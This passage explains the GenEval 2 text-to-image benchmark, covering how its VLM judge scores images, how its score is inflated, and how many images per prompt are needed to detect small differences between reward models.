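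The replacement benchmark, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts that combine between three and ten elements, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". Each object, attribute, number or relation is one element. People accepted at most 35.8% of a generator's images as fully correct, so there is plenty of room to measure progress. Instead of a detector, it uses the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B and asks one question about each element. With P₁ to P_N for the probabilities of the right answers, the image's score is their geometric mean:

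score = (P₁ · P₂ · … · P_N)^(1/N).

Kamath and colleagues found that this score ranked a fully correct image above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore. It was also more reliable than VQAScore on images from generators newer than the judging VLM. But it is too high as an absolute measure. If nine elements each have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth is clearly wrong, with a probability of 0.05, the score is still 0.73. This helps explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores 44.6%, while people accepted 31.0% of its images.

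GenEval 2 would be a harder and more relevant test of the eight reward models, because many of its prompts depend on which attribute or number belongs to which object. But its standard judge, Qwen3-VL, belongs to the same family as the VLM inside the CrossPairs model, so the two may make the same mistakes, as CLIP and GenEval's colour judge may. People or a VLM from another family could judge the chosen images instead. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a study of generators that learn from their own corrected images, adds InternVL3.5-38B as a second judge. It also estimates the standard error of the GenEval 2 score. With one image per prompt, the error is about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein, and with four images it falls to 0.6 and 1.2. Detecting a 2-point lead, like the one CrossPairs had on GenEval, would take at least four images per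 prompt.
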